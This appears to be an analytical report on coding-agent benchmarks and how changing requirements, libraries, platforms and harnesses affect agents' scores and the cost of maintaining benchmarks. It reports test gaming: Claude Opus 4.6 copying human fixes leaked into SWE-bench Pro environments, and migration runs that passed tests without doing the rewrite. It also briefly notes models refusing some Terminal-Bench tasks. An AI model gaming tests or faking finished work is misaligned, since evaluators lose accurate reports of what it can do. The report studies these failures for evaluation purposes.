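The researchers criticise other multi-turn benchmarks as "largely static" because the sequence of requests is set in advance. That is true of SWE-STEPS, SlopCodeBench and EvoCode-Bench. FeatureLoop skips requests that an agent has already met, but its final target does not change. SWE-EVO has no sequence of requests. All five are fixed benchmarks like SWE-bench, and they can likewise become saturated or leak into training data.

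This matters for the argument by Saxena and colleagues because it separates two complaints about SWE-bench. The first is that SWE-bench doesn't test whether an agent can cope with a new requirement. A fixed benchmark can test this, and several now do. The online shop could save its January and June rules as a two-stage task, with a test for day 20 whose expected result changes from "accept" to "refuse", and use it to compare agents for years. The second complaint is that a benchmark can't contain a rule the company hasn't thought of yet, and staging the tasks doesn't solve that problem.

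A simulated user doesn't solve this second problem, since it works towards the original task. It also makes agents harder to compare, because two agents may get different requests.

### Whether one-request scores pick the same agents

A company could still choose its agent by a one-request score if the agents that scored higher also did better when requirements arrived in stages. In FeatureLoop, GPT-6 Astra came first both when it received all the requirements upfront and when it received them in stages with corrections, but the order below it changed a good deal. With staged requirements, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from eighth to joint second, and the 20-point gap between Astra and Kimi K3 shrank to less than two points, or a single task. The rank correlation between the two settings across the 12 models is about 0.71, close to the 0.74 between the public and private parts of SWE-bench Pro.

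In EvoCode-Bench, scores on reference code and on the agent's own code correlated at about 0.90 across 13 agents. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first to third between the two, but the top three agents were the same. In SWE-STEPS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly led on separate pull requests but fell behind GPT-5.2 on chained ones, though by only four pull requests out of 80.

One-request scores therefore seem good enough to rule out weak agents. A company that is choosing among the leading agents and plans to let one build on its own earlier work would learn more from a staged test, particularly one that also counts how often someone has to step in. In FeatureLoop, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the same number of tasks with about two corrections each, while Grok 4.6 completed four fewer and needed nearly three.

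## Experiments in which tools, interfaces and platforms change

Company software can need updating even when its requirements stay the same. For example, code can stop working when a library's maintainers remove a function or a platform team replaces the build tools. In 2026, researchers reproduced several such changes in experiments. Some tested coding agents, while others tested agents that use a service without editing its code.

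### An online shop in successive versions

A customer-service agent looks up orders and starts refunds by calling tools, which here are functions in the shop's software. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the University of California, Berkeley, present ProEvolve, which produces linked versions of such a service. They represent the service as a graph in which the nodes are pieces of information, such as a user ID or an order ID, and the links are relations between them or tools that lead from one to another.

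Each new version comes from an edit to the graph of the previous one, and everything the edit doesn't affect stays the same. There are three kinds of edit:

- Adding a capability, such as price alerts.
- Reorganising access, for example with one tool that goes straight from an order to its refunds, which used to take several calls.
- Removing a capability, such as the shopping cart.

The table shows what has to change when a shop introduces payment in instalments, one of the paper's examples. The names of the record and the tool come from the paper, and the other details are invented.

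| Part of the service | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Data structure | A new record, InstallmentPlan, linked to the order |
| Stored data | Plans for some of the sample orders |
| Tools | get_installment_schedule, and a checkout that offers instalments |
| Software tests | Checks that the new tools return the right plan |
| Tasks for the agent | A customer asks when the next payment is due |

If someone added only the tool, it would have no plans to look up, so the customer's question would go unanswered. The graph records which parts depend on one another, so an AI agent can use it to write the code for all of them together.

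Li and colleagues grade each step of a task by whether the agent obtained the necessary facts, such as the due date. The grade doesn't depend on which tools the agent called, so the method still works when a later version offers a shortcut.

The researchers generated 50 sequences of versions of an online shop, each with the same original followed by three successors. This gives 200 versions, 50 of them identical, and 3,000 tasks. A smaller trial with an airline booking service has 20 versions and 300 tasks. The table gives the share of task steps each model completed in the shop.

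| Model | Original | After addition | After reorganisation | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

All five models did worse after the removal than just before it, and the average fell from 58% to 42%. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task in the last version, up from 8.1 in the original, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

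The removal may not explain the whole fall, because each version has its own tasks and the later ones may be harder. Some tasks were also faulty. Li and colleagues examined a sample of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and found that about 20 to 25% involved steps that no available tool could carry out. In the airline trial, removal cut Claude's success rate from 54% to 27% but lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by only a few points.

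Li and colleagues also gave the agents memories of earlier versions, as full records of past conversations or as summaries. Averaged over the four versions, the agent made fewer tool calls but also completed fewer steps in six of the ten combinations of model and memory. This is probably because memories become misleading when the tools change. But the results are noisy. The original shop has no earlier version to remember, so memory shouldn't matter there, yet Qwen completed 59% of the steps without it and 41% with summaries.

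All of these agents call tools rather than edit code, so any conclusion about coding agents is an inference. A coding agent that finds a function missing can often read the library's source and rewrite the call, which might make it more resilient. But it may also have to find dozens of places that use the function. Li and colleagues say that applying their method to software engineering would require more domain expertise and human validation.

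### Library upgrades

Experiments on library upgrades test coding agents directly. A new version of a library can break the code that uses it by removing or renaming a function, which usually makes the program fail with an error. It can also keep the function but change what it does. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) gives an example from the JavaScript library lodash. In an old version, a function called with the number 3 returned three random items from a list. In a newer version, the same call ignores the number and returns one item. A chat program that used the function to suggest coffee shops still ran after the upgrade but ended up with an empty list.

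In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built DepBench, a benchmark of 203 tasks based on real library upgrades in JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python projects. They started with 4,660 pull requests in which bots proposed new library versions, and looked for cases where a person also had to repair the project's code. An agent gets the old repository and an instruction to upgrade, and has an hour to change the version and fix whatever breaks.

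To make sure that the upgrade really caused the breakage, the researchers split each pull request into the version change, the code repair and the tests. They kept a task only if all four of these checks gave the required result:

| State of the repository | Required result |
|---|---|
| Original | Pass |
| With the version change and the new tests | Fail |
| With the version change, the repair and the new tests | Pass |
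| With the repair and the new tests, but the old library version | Fail |

The second check shows that the upgrade requires a repair, and the third shows that the developer's repair works. The fourth excludes tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 49.3% | 43.3% | 28.1% |
| Codex | 48.8% | – | – |
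| OpenCode | 39.9% | 38.9% | 26.1% |
| Claude Code | 34.5% | 41.4% | 28.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on DepBench than on SWE-benchVerified, where both solved more than 80% of the tasks. But DepBench excludes routine upgrades that a bot can finish alone, so a company can't use the scores to estimate what share of all its upgrades an agent could handle. GPT-5.5 also solved more tasks than Claude in Copilot CLI but fewer in Claude Code, so the models' ranking depends on the harness.

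The most common problem was incomplete migration, which occurred in 36.5% of failed runs. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an upgrade of a Go library for GitLab, in which IDs changed to a larger integer type. GPT-5.5 updated part of the code but converted the IDs back to the old type in a helper function, and the hidden tests required the new type. However, the library's migration guide explicitly allows this conversion. The failure looks more like the Pylint task in SWE-bench, where the tests depended on an unstated choice by the developer, than like a mistake by the agent.

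Their other case study has a similar ambiguity. After an upgrade of Gremlin, a database query language, adding one to the largest allowed integer causes an error. GPT-5.5 wrote extra code to preserve the old behaviour, but the tests required the error. Whether the new behaviour is right depends on what the project's users need, which the instruction to upgrade doesn't specify. Some of the 65 tasks that no combination solved may be unfair for the same reason, so the true success rates could be higher.

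Luo and colleagues then gave the agents written advice to read the migration guide, search for every use of the changed functions and test the result. With this advice, GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks instead of 100 in Copilot CLI and 105 instead of 99 in Codex, though the gain in Codex could easily be due to chance.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) covers the supplier's side of an upgrade. An agent takes a Python package through a series of releases, building each one on its own earlier code. The benchmark has 155 upgrades across nine packages. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour. It broke about one existing test for every four new ones it passed (a precision of 80.6%), even though it had one chance per release to fix errors that stopped the code from running.

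### Replacing a whole technology stack

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on changes much larger than a library upgrade, in which they move an entire repository to another programming language, framework, platform or set of build tools. The 20 tasks use open-source projects such as the database SQLite, and agents have 6 to 30 hours per task.

Behavioural tests can't show that such a migration has happened. In SWE-bench, the original code fails the fail-to-pass tests, so passing them is evidence that the agent changed something. A migration should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so the original code already passes every behavioural test, and adding more wouldn't help. An agent told to rewrite a C library in Rust could keep the C code, put a thin layer of Rust on top and still pass every test.

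Comparing edits, as Saxena and colleagues proposed for Microsoft's migration, would show that something had changed but not that the software still worked. Hong and colleagues check for both in three stages:

1. **Migration audit:** A language model reads the old and new code and answers specific questions, such as whether the old language still does the work. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides.
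2. **Behavioural tests:** The new version must give the same outputs as the original in every recorded check. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks.
3. **Agentic verification:** Six coding agents have an hour each to look for differences that the fixed tests missed. An objection counts only if the agent supplies a test that the original passes and the new version fails.

The score for one task is

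score = A × T × (0.4 + 0.6 × s ÷ 6)

A is 1 if the migration passes the audit and 0 if it doesn't, T is 1 if it passes the behavioural tests and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the number of the six verifiers that find no difference. If four verifiers find no difference, the score is 0.8, but Hong and colleagues accept a migration as complete only if all six do.

They ran eight models with various reasoning settings, for a total of 520 runs:

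| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed both the audit and the tests | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every test | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one test | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifier found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

The best setup used Claude Opus 5 and averaged 47.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.5 and Kimi K3 with 19.5. For 13 of the 20 tasks, no model produced an accepted solution. Agents averaged 31.4 on build tool changes but only 5.6 on language changes.

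Behavioural tests alone would have given full marks to 118 runs, including the 30 that failed the audit. Hong and colleagues say those 30 runs skipped the migration, but that description is too harsh for at least five of them. In those five, the agent rewrote the text-formatting program cmark in Rust but copied the C code statement by statement, including its manual memory management. A company that wanted Rust for its memory safety would have good reason to reject the result, but the agent had done a lot of the work.

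The other checks are strict too. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% got at least 99% of the behavioural checks right, and 18 runs missed exactly one check. Four models failed to migrate a web application from Vue to React only because the home page's address ended in "/" instead of "/#/". Hong and colleagues point out that this would break existing bookmarks, but a developer could probably fix it quickly. The scores are a better guide to whether an agent can finish a migration unaided than to how much work it would save.

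The result also depends on the verifiers. The two that used Claude Opus 5 found a difference in more than half of the migrations they checked, while the other four did so in about a quarter. Without those two, 46 migrations would have passed instead of 28. If the researchers replace the verifiers with stronger models, scores on the same 20 tasks will fall, and the old scores won't be comparable with the new ones.

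### The agent also changes

A company's coding agent is software that people keep updating. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, study what happens as a harness grows. The researchers, most of them at Salesforce, add three kinds of capability in stages: tools, written procedures called skills, and helper agents to which a lead agent can delegate work. They never change or remove a capability once it is available. The 802 tasks come from a benchmark of company workflows and another of varied computer work.

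An agent can get worse at old tasks because it has more options. Performance on earlier tasks fell by a relative 12.1% when agents had more tools, 13.8% when they had more skills and 46.4% when they had more helper agents. Agents without memory or other adaptation passed fewer than one in ten of the helper-agent tasks, so even the 46.4% fall may amount to only a few percentage points.

On company workflows, however, agents with the full set of tools passed 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.0% when they had only the tools listed as necessary for each task. With the full set, they also used almost three times as many tokens.

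Memory of earlier stages also helped more than in ProEvolve, at least on company workflows, where the best method raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6%. On the other tasks, the same method lowered it from 12.2% to 10.1%. One reason for the better result may be that a memory of how to use a tool stays correct if the tool never changes. Ke and colleagues ran some of the tasks with the coding harnesses Codex and Claude Code, but the tasks weren't software maintenance.

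Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about coding agents in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model throughout. Each release attempted every task twice, making 3,500 runs in total.

The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Token use per task rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. One release came out a day after its predecessor and had the same 26% success rate but used 52% more tokens. All of its changes had passed the project's automated tests.

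We can estimate how much of the variation in success is due to chance. The two runs of a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. If a task has a probability p of success, its two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) averages about 0.0615. A release's score is the average of 100 runs, so its standard error from run-to-run chance is √(0.0615 ÷ 100) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. Among 35 equally good releases, the best and worst scores would typically be about 10 points apart. The actual gap was 16 points, which suggests that some releases really were better than others.

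The study covers one harness and one fairly small model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But other harnesses change quickly too. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 12.4 releases a week for Codex and 18.0 for OpenCode. Those counts probably include previews, since Qwen Code had 288 total releases but fewer than 50 stable ones. Many of these programs update themselves or prompt users to upgrade, so a company's agent can change without anyone there deciding to change it.

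A benchmark score therefore describes one release of the harness with one version of the model. In DepBench, the choice of harness alone changed GPT-5.5's score by almost 15 points. A company that relies on a score should record both versions and, when it reruns the tasks after an update, compare the cost as well as the success rate.

### What researchers have tested on coding agents

| Kind of change | Tested on coding agents? | Main evidence |
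|---|---|---|
| A new library version | Yes | DepBench, 203 tasks |
| A new language, framework, platform or set of build tools | Yes | SWE Refactor Bench, 20 tasks, and OS-Bench, 140 tasks |
| A new release of the agent's harness | Yes, with one harness and one model | 35 releases of Qwen Code |
| More tools, skills or helper agents | Only on other kinds of work | EvoHarnessBench |
| A service that gains, reorganises and loses functions over several versions | No, only on tool-calling agents | ProEvolve |
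| New company policies or access permissions | No | Li and colleagues plan to add them to ProEvolve |

The evidence is strongest for changes to the code's technical foundations, where the original program or the new library version largely determines the right behaviour. It is weakest for changes to a company's own rules, which Saxena and colleagues also had in mind when they criticised static benchmarks. The SWE-Shift experiment changed tools or the running system while a coding agent was working, but it didn't follow a service through successive versions.

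In DepBench, SWE Refactor Bench and OS-Bench, adapting to the change is the whole task. A company also needs to know how well an agent will do ordinary work afterwards, such as adding a feature on a platform newer than most of its training data. None of these experiments tests this directly by giving the same agents the same feature request on the old and new platforms and checking whether the agent that did best on the old one still does best on the new one.

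## Observations from private and production code

A few groups have tested agents on companies' code, and others have asked software maintainers whether they would accept an agent's work. These observations cover what controlled experiments usually leave out, such as local conventions, vague requests and changes that involve several services. But a company's code differs from a public benchmark in many ways, so when agents score lower on it, it is hard to tell why.

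### Public and commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro provides the closest comparison, with 731 public tasks and 276 commercial tasks made from repositories that Deng and colleagues bought from 18 startups. Scale AI publishes the scores on the commercial tasks but keeps the code private.

A comparison is fair only if the agents worked under similar limits on both sets. For 2025, the table uses the public runs with a 50-turn limit, which seem to match the commercial runs best. The 2026 figures come from Deng and colleagues' public leaderboard and from a copy of the commercial one that the coding-tool vendor Morph made in September. All four 2026 models used the mini-swe-agent harness on both sets. The margins of error treat each set as a random sample of tasks.

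| Model | Results from | Public | Commercial | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |
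| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

Every model did worse on the commercial tasks, and in six of the ten rows the drop is larger than the margin of error. Comparing the two leaderboards directly shows much larger drops for some older models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scores 42.7% on the public leaderboard and 9.1% on the commercial one, but using its public score from the shorter runs removes about 25 points of that gap.

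### Why the commercial scores are lower

Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gap between public and commercial scores. The 2025 models came out before SWE-bench Pro, so they can't have trained on copies of the benchmark, although they may have seen the public projects and their fixes. If copies had leaked into later training data, the gap should have grown. Instead, the 2026 models kept 73 to 91% of their public score on the commercial tasks, compared with 52 to 78% for the 2025 models. The two groups used different harnesses, so this comparison is limited evidence.

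An agent can also find the answer during the run. According to Morph, a user of mini-swe-agent reported in March 2026 that SWE-bench Pro's environments contained each project's full history, including the human fix. In a trial of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this 21% of the time. If the flaw had raised only the public scores, Opus 4.6's score should have been much lower on the commercial tasks, but it fell the least of the four 2026 models' scores. The commercial environments may have had the same flaw, and Scale AI hasn't published which version of the harness produced each score.

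The commercial tasks may simply be harder. In some public repositories, no model solved 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than half. With only 11 public and 18 commercial repositories, the choice of repositories alone could produce a gap this large. The margins in the table don't include this variation, so the real uncertainty is larger. Deng and colleagues broke down the results by language, repository and size of change only for the public set, so outsiders can't compare tasks of similar difficulty across the two sets. They also can't check the commercial tasks for faults, as OpenAI did with the public ones.

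Deng and colleagues favour a third explanation, that company codebases are harder to navigate. This is plausible because a particular startup's billing rules may be new to an agent trained on thousands of open-source web applications. But the code comes from early-stage startups, so it may not represent a bank's thirty-year-old systems.

Scale AI could narrow this down using another 858 unreleased tasks from 12 public repositories. If agents did as well on these as on the public tasks, leaked tasks would be an unlikely cause of the gap, and the commercial code itself would look more important. Scale AI doesn't plan to put those results on its public leaderboards. It also has a commercial interest in the question. In their launch announcement, Deng and colleagues call the drop in scores on commercial code a "critical finding" and end with an offer to match customers with Scale AI's experts.

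### Requests as developers type them

Developers who use a coding assistant rarely write a formal bug report. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), a paper from Microsoft, tests how much this matters. The researchers studied how developers phrase requests in usage records from a popular chat-based coding agent, then used the patterns they found to rewrite the formal issues in existing benchmarks as messages a developer might type.

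In an invented chat version of the scikit-learn bug report, a developer might write only "HuberRegressor crashes on boolean input, can you fix it?" The agent would have to work out that the library should convert the values to numbers rather than, say, show a clearer error message.

The researchers rewrote the formal issues in SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript part of Multi-SWE-bench and a private Microsoft benchmark called SWE-Bench C# as chat messages. They found that the formal issues overestimated some models' abilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks and by about 10 to 16% on the private one. These percentages seem to be relative, so a model that solved 60% of tasks with the formal issues and 40% with the chat messages would count as a 50% overestimate.

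The smaller change on private code is consistent with models having partly memorized the public benchmarks. A model might reproduce a memorized fix when given the exact wording of a well-known issue but not when given a paraphrase. But the C# issues may also have been shorter to begin with, or the researchers may have left out fewer details when rewriting them. The three benchmarks also differ in language and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memorization.

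Short requests also make automatic grading less reliable. When Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements and function names from SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, leaving only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions, the same problem as in the Pylint task. Some of the drop in the Microsoft experiment may have the same cause.

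At work, an agent that gets a vague message can ask the developer what it means. SWE-bench gives agents nobody to ask, so an agent that always guesses could score well and still be irritating to work with. HiL-Bench, a separate benchmark from Scale AI's research site, Scale Labs, tests whether agents notice missing information and ask useful questions. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads it with 79.7%, compared with 65.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

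### Ten tasks from licensed company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) comes closer to ordinary company work. The firm licensed private production code from companies, including an event-planning app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that processes bank statements. It tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, with eight runs per task, for a total of 640 runs.

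One task concerns a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service for each buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt no matter how the business handles tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem but still issue the invoice. After payment, the code must file the sale with the tax service under the same invoice number.

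Little of this is hard to program, but it is hard to find out which rule applies to which business and to keep the database, the billing code and the tax service consistent. An agent could write a correct tax calculation and still send a real sale to the test version of the tax service. It couldn't make that mistake in a typical SWE-bench Verified task.

| Model | Harness | Successful runs out of 80 | Score |
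|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

The 640 runs sound like a lot of evidence, but repeating a task doesn't tell us how an agent would do on a different one. Let p be an agent's success rate and r the correlation between runs of the same task. If the ten tasks were a random sample of company work, the margin of error would be

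1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1 + 7r) ÷ 80)

For Fable 5.1, this gives a margin of 10.7 points if runs of the same task are unrelated (r = 0) and 30.2 points if they always have the same result (r = 1). The repeated runs of the Qwen Code harness suggest a correlation of about 0.7, which would make the margin about 26 points. Fable 5.1's success rate on similar work could then be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

Comparisons between agents are somewhat safer because the agents all attempted the same tasks. But each task is worth 10 points, twice the gap between first and second place, so replacing one task could change the winner.

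GPT-5.6 Sol solves nearly all of SWE-bench Verified but succeeded in only 16.2% of its runs on these ten tasks. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so ten tasks are enough to show that these particular tasks are much harder than Verified. But they weren't a random sample. Specific Labs chose them, and it builds benchmarks from licensed code, so it benefits if people conclude that public benchmarks are too easy. The code is also private, so outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair.

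### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

Someone normally has to approve an agent's patch before a company uses it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines that step with four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Merging a PR (pull request) into main adds its changes to the project's main version.

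The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks, but the maintainers would have merged a passing patch for only about 21%.

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by the human rate of 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

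The adjustment is fairly rough. With only 47 human patches, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR leaves out of its calculations. The adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. It is also unclear why the maintainers rejected so many human patches. They may disagree with one another, or the projects' standards may have risen since the original merge. Rising standards would be a real example of changing requirements, but METR's design can't distinguish them from disagreement among maintainers.

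The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- It didn't solve the problem or contained bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tasks as those two models but wrote noticeably worse code, a difference the benchmark score doesn't show.

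METR warns against treating these rejections as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass.

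METR also looked for the opposite error, where the tests reject a patch that a maintainer would accept, and found it on one of the 27 issues it checked. That is surprisingly few given OpenAI's audit of Verified, although OpenAI had concentrated on the tasks that its model kept failing.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to judge patches as a maintainer would. Its authors work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source repositories and decided what would make them refuse a patch. Tests and a language model apply those criteria, so no maintainer has to read each new submission.

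One FrontierCode task requires a single function to print every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the other lines would still go to the old place. FrontierCode rejects the patch for this reason. This criterion is unusual because it takes later changes to the code into account.

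At launch, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch that violates any essential criterion gets zero, and the rest get a weighted score for quality. Lu and colleagues say their grading makes 81% fewer mistakes than other leading benchmarks, but they keep the tasks private, so others can't easily check this claim. They also don't report how often a second maintainer would approve the patches that pass. Given METR's result with human patches, that figure would help show how much of a low score reflects one person's taste.

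### Private tasks can go out of date too

Keeping code private protects it from leaks but doesn't keep it current. The commercial part of SWE-bench Pro had the same number of tasks in September 2026 as when it came out a year earlier. Deng and colleagues bought the startups' repositories, and a purchased copy doesn't reflect later changes in the business.

Benchmark makers sometimes revise their benchmarks. Scale Labs now has a leaderboard for the second version of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* uses only results from a revised version of Cognition's benchmark, which still has 150 tasks. Neither revision is evidence that anyone replaced a task because a company changed its rules.

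Meta comes closer by periodically rebuilding its tasks, but Jha and colleagues don't say how often, and a rebuilt task may still test a requirement that hasn't changed for years.

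## The cost of revising benchmarks by hand and of refreshing them automatically

Meta periodically rebuilds its tasks because old ones stop working, and any company that keeps its own benchmark can expect to do similar work. The amount of work is hard to estimate because benchmark makers often publish how many people helped but not how many hours they worked.

### Effort per usable task

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) gives the fullest record of the work needed to build a benchmark by hand. It simulates a software company where agents do office work as well as programming. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours writing 175 tasks from scratch, along with the data and a grading program for each. That is about 17 hours per task, but only some of the more complex tasks took over 10 hours each, so the total probably includes a lot of shared work, such as reviews and final checks.

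Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a far lower figure in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They spent about 200 hours setting up working environments for 2,438 Python tasks, or about five minutes per task, and used 10,000 CPU core-hours. They took the tasks from existing pull requests in 11 projects, and the 200 hours don't include a review of requests and tests like the one for SWE-bench Verified.

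To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers and had three of them check each of 1,699 tasks, or 5,097 reviews in all. It discarded 68.3% of the tasks and kept 500 of the rest, which works out to about ten reviews per task kept. For *Multi-SWE-bench*, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check each of 2,456 candidates and kept 1,632, or about three reviews per task kept. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it dropped a task if even one reviewer found a serious problem.

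| Benchmark | Recorded effort | Usable tasks | Effort per task | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 3,000 hours | 175 | 17 hours | Writing and checking new tasks |
| SWE-Gym | 200 hours | 2,438 | 5 minutes | Setting up environments |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5,097 reviews | 500 | 10 reviews | Screening existing tasks |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 4,912 reviews | 1,632 | 3 reviews | Screening collected tasks |

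Neither screening project reports how many hours the work took. If each review took half an hour, which is only a guess, SWE-bench Verified would have taken about 2,550 hours, or about five per task. Multi-SWE-bench took about a year to develop, but its 68 outsourced annotators worked only on the final check, so the project took far less than 68 person-years.

Even ten reviews per task don't guarantee a clean benchmark, since OpenAI later found at least 82 faulty tasks in Verified.

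### Why benchmark makers revise tasks

Saxena and colleagues attribute this kind of work to changing requirements, but the teams that built the SWE-bench variants did it for other reasons, as *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) confirms.

Terminal-Bench is a better test of the claim because its makers publish what they change and why. Its agents do command-line tasks, such as making a database query run faster. The table combines the release notes with the version history in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

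| Version | Released | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, better-checked tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks fixed |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 fixed |

According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine of the 28 tasks fixed in version 2.1 relied on outside software or services that had changed since the benchmark was built. Another eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Other tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as a database task whose instructions specified a query in one dialect of SQL while its tests required another.

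For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to attempt, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team doesn't report any task revisions prompted by users wanting the software to do something different.

The nine tasks with changed dependencies come closest to what Saxena and colleagues describe. Developers call such changes dependency drift, and they can affect a benchmark that nobody has edited. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench's build files generally don't specify exact library versions, so two people who build the same environment a year apart may get different libraries. The build fails if a package has disappeared. To avoid these problems, Epoch AI published ready-made images for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks.

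A saved image can't preserve a website or online service. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used saved images, but its tasks could still connect to the internet. An earlier task asked agents to download a YouTube video, and Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that YouTube changed its defences against bots so often that a solution might work one day and fail the next.

SWE-bench itself has no comparable record of repairs. Since June 2024, the news list on the SWE-bench website has included a move to Docker, several new benchmarks and new agents, but no repairs to the original tasks.

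### Estimating the upkeep

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the work needed to keep a benchmark valid:

hours per month = N × s × h

N is the number of tasks, s is the share that become invalid in a month, and h is the number of hours it takes to repair one.

Terminal-Bench's makers found that dependency drift had affected nine of its 89 tasks in the six months between versions 2.0 and 2.1, which gives a rough s of about 1.7% a month (9 ÷ 89 ÷ 6). The share may be lower for tasks that don't use the internet.

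Suppose a company has 200 tasks. In the table, only the 1.7% comes from data, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Situation | Share invalidated | Hours per repair | Hours that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency drift only | 1.7% | 4 | 14 |
| Drift and some changed requirements | 5% | 4 | 40 |
| A new policy that affects every task | 100% | 1 | 200 |

Forty hours a month is about a quarter of one person's job. A large company could easily spare that time, but a small team might struggle to, especially in a month when a rule such as the ban on customer data in log files affects every task.

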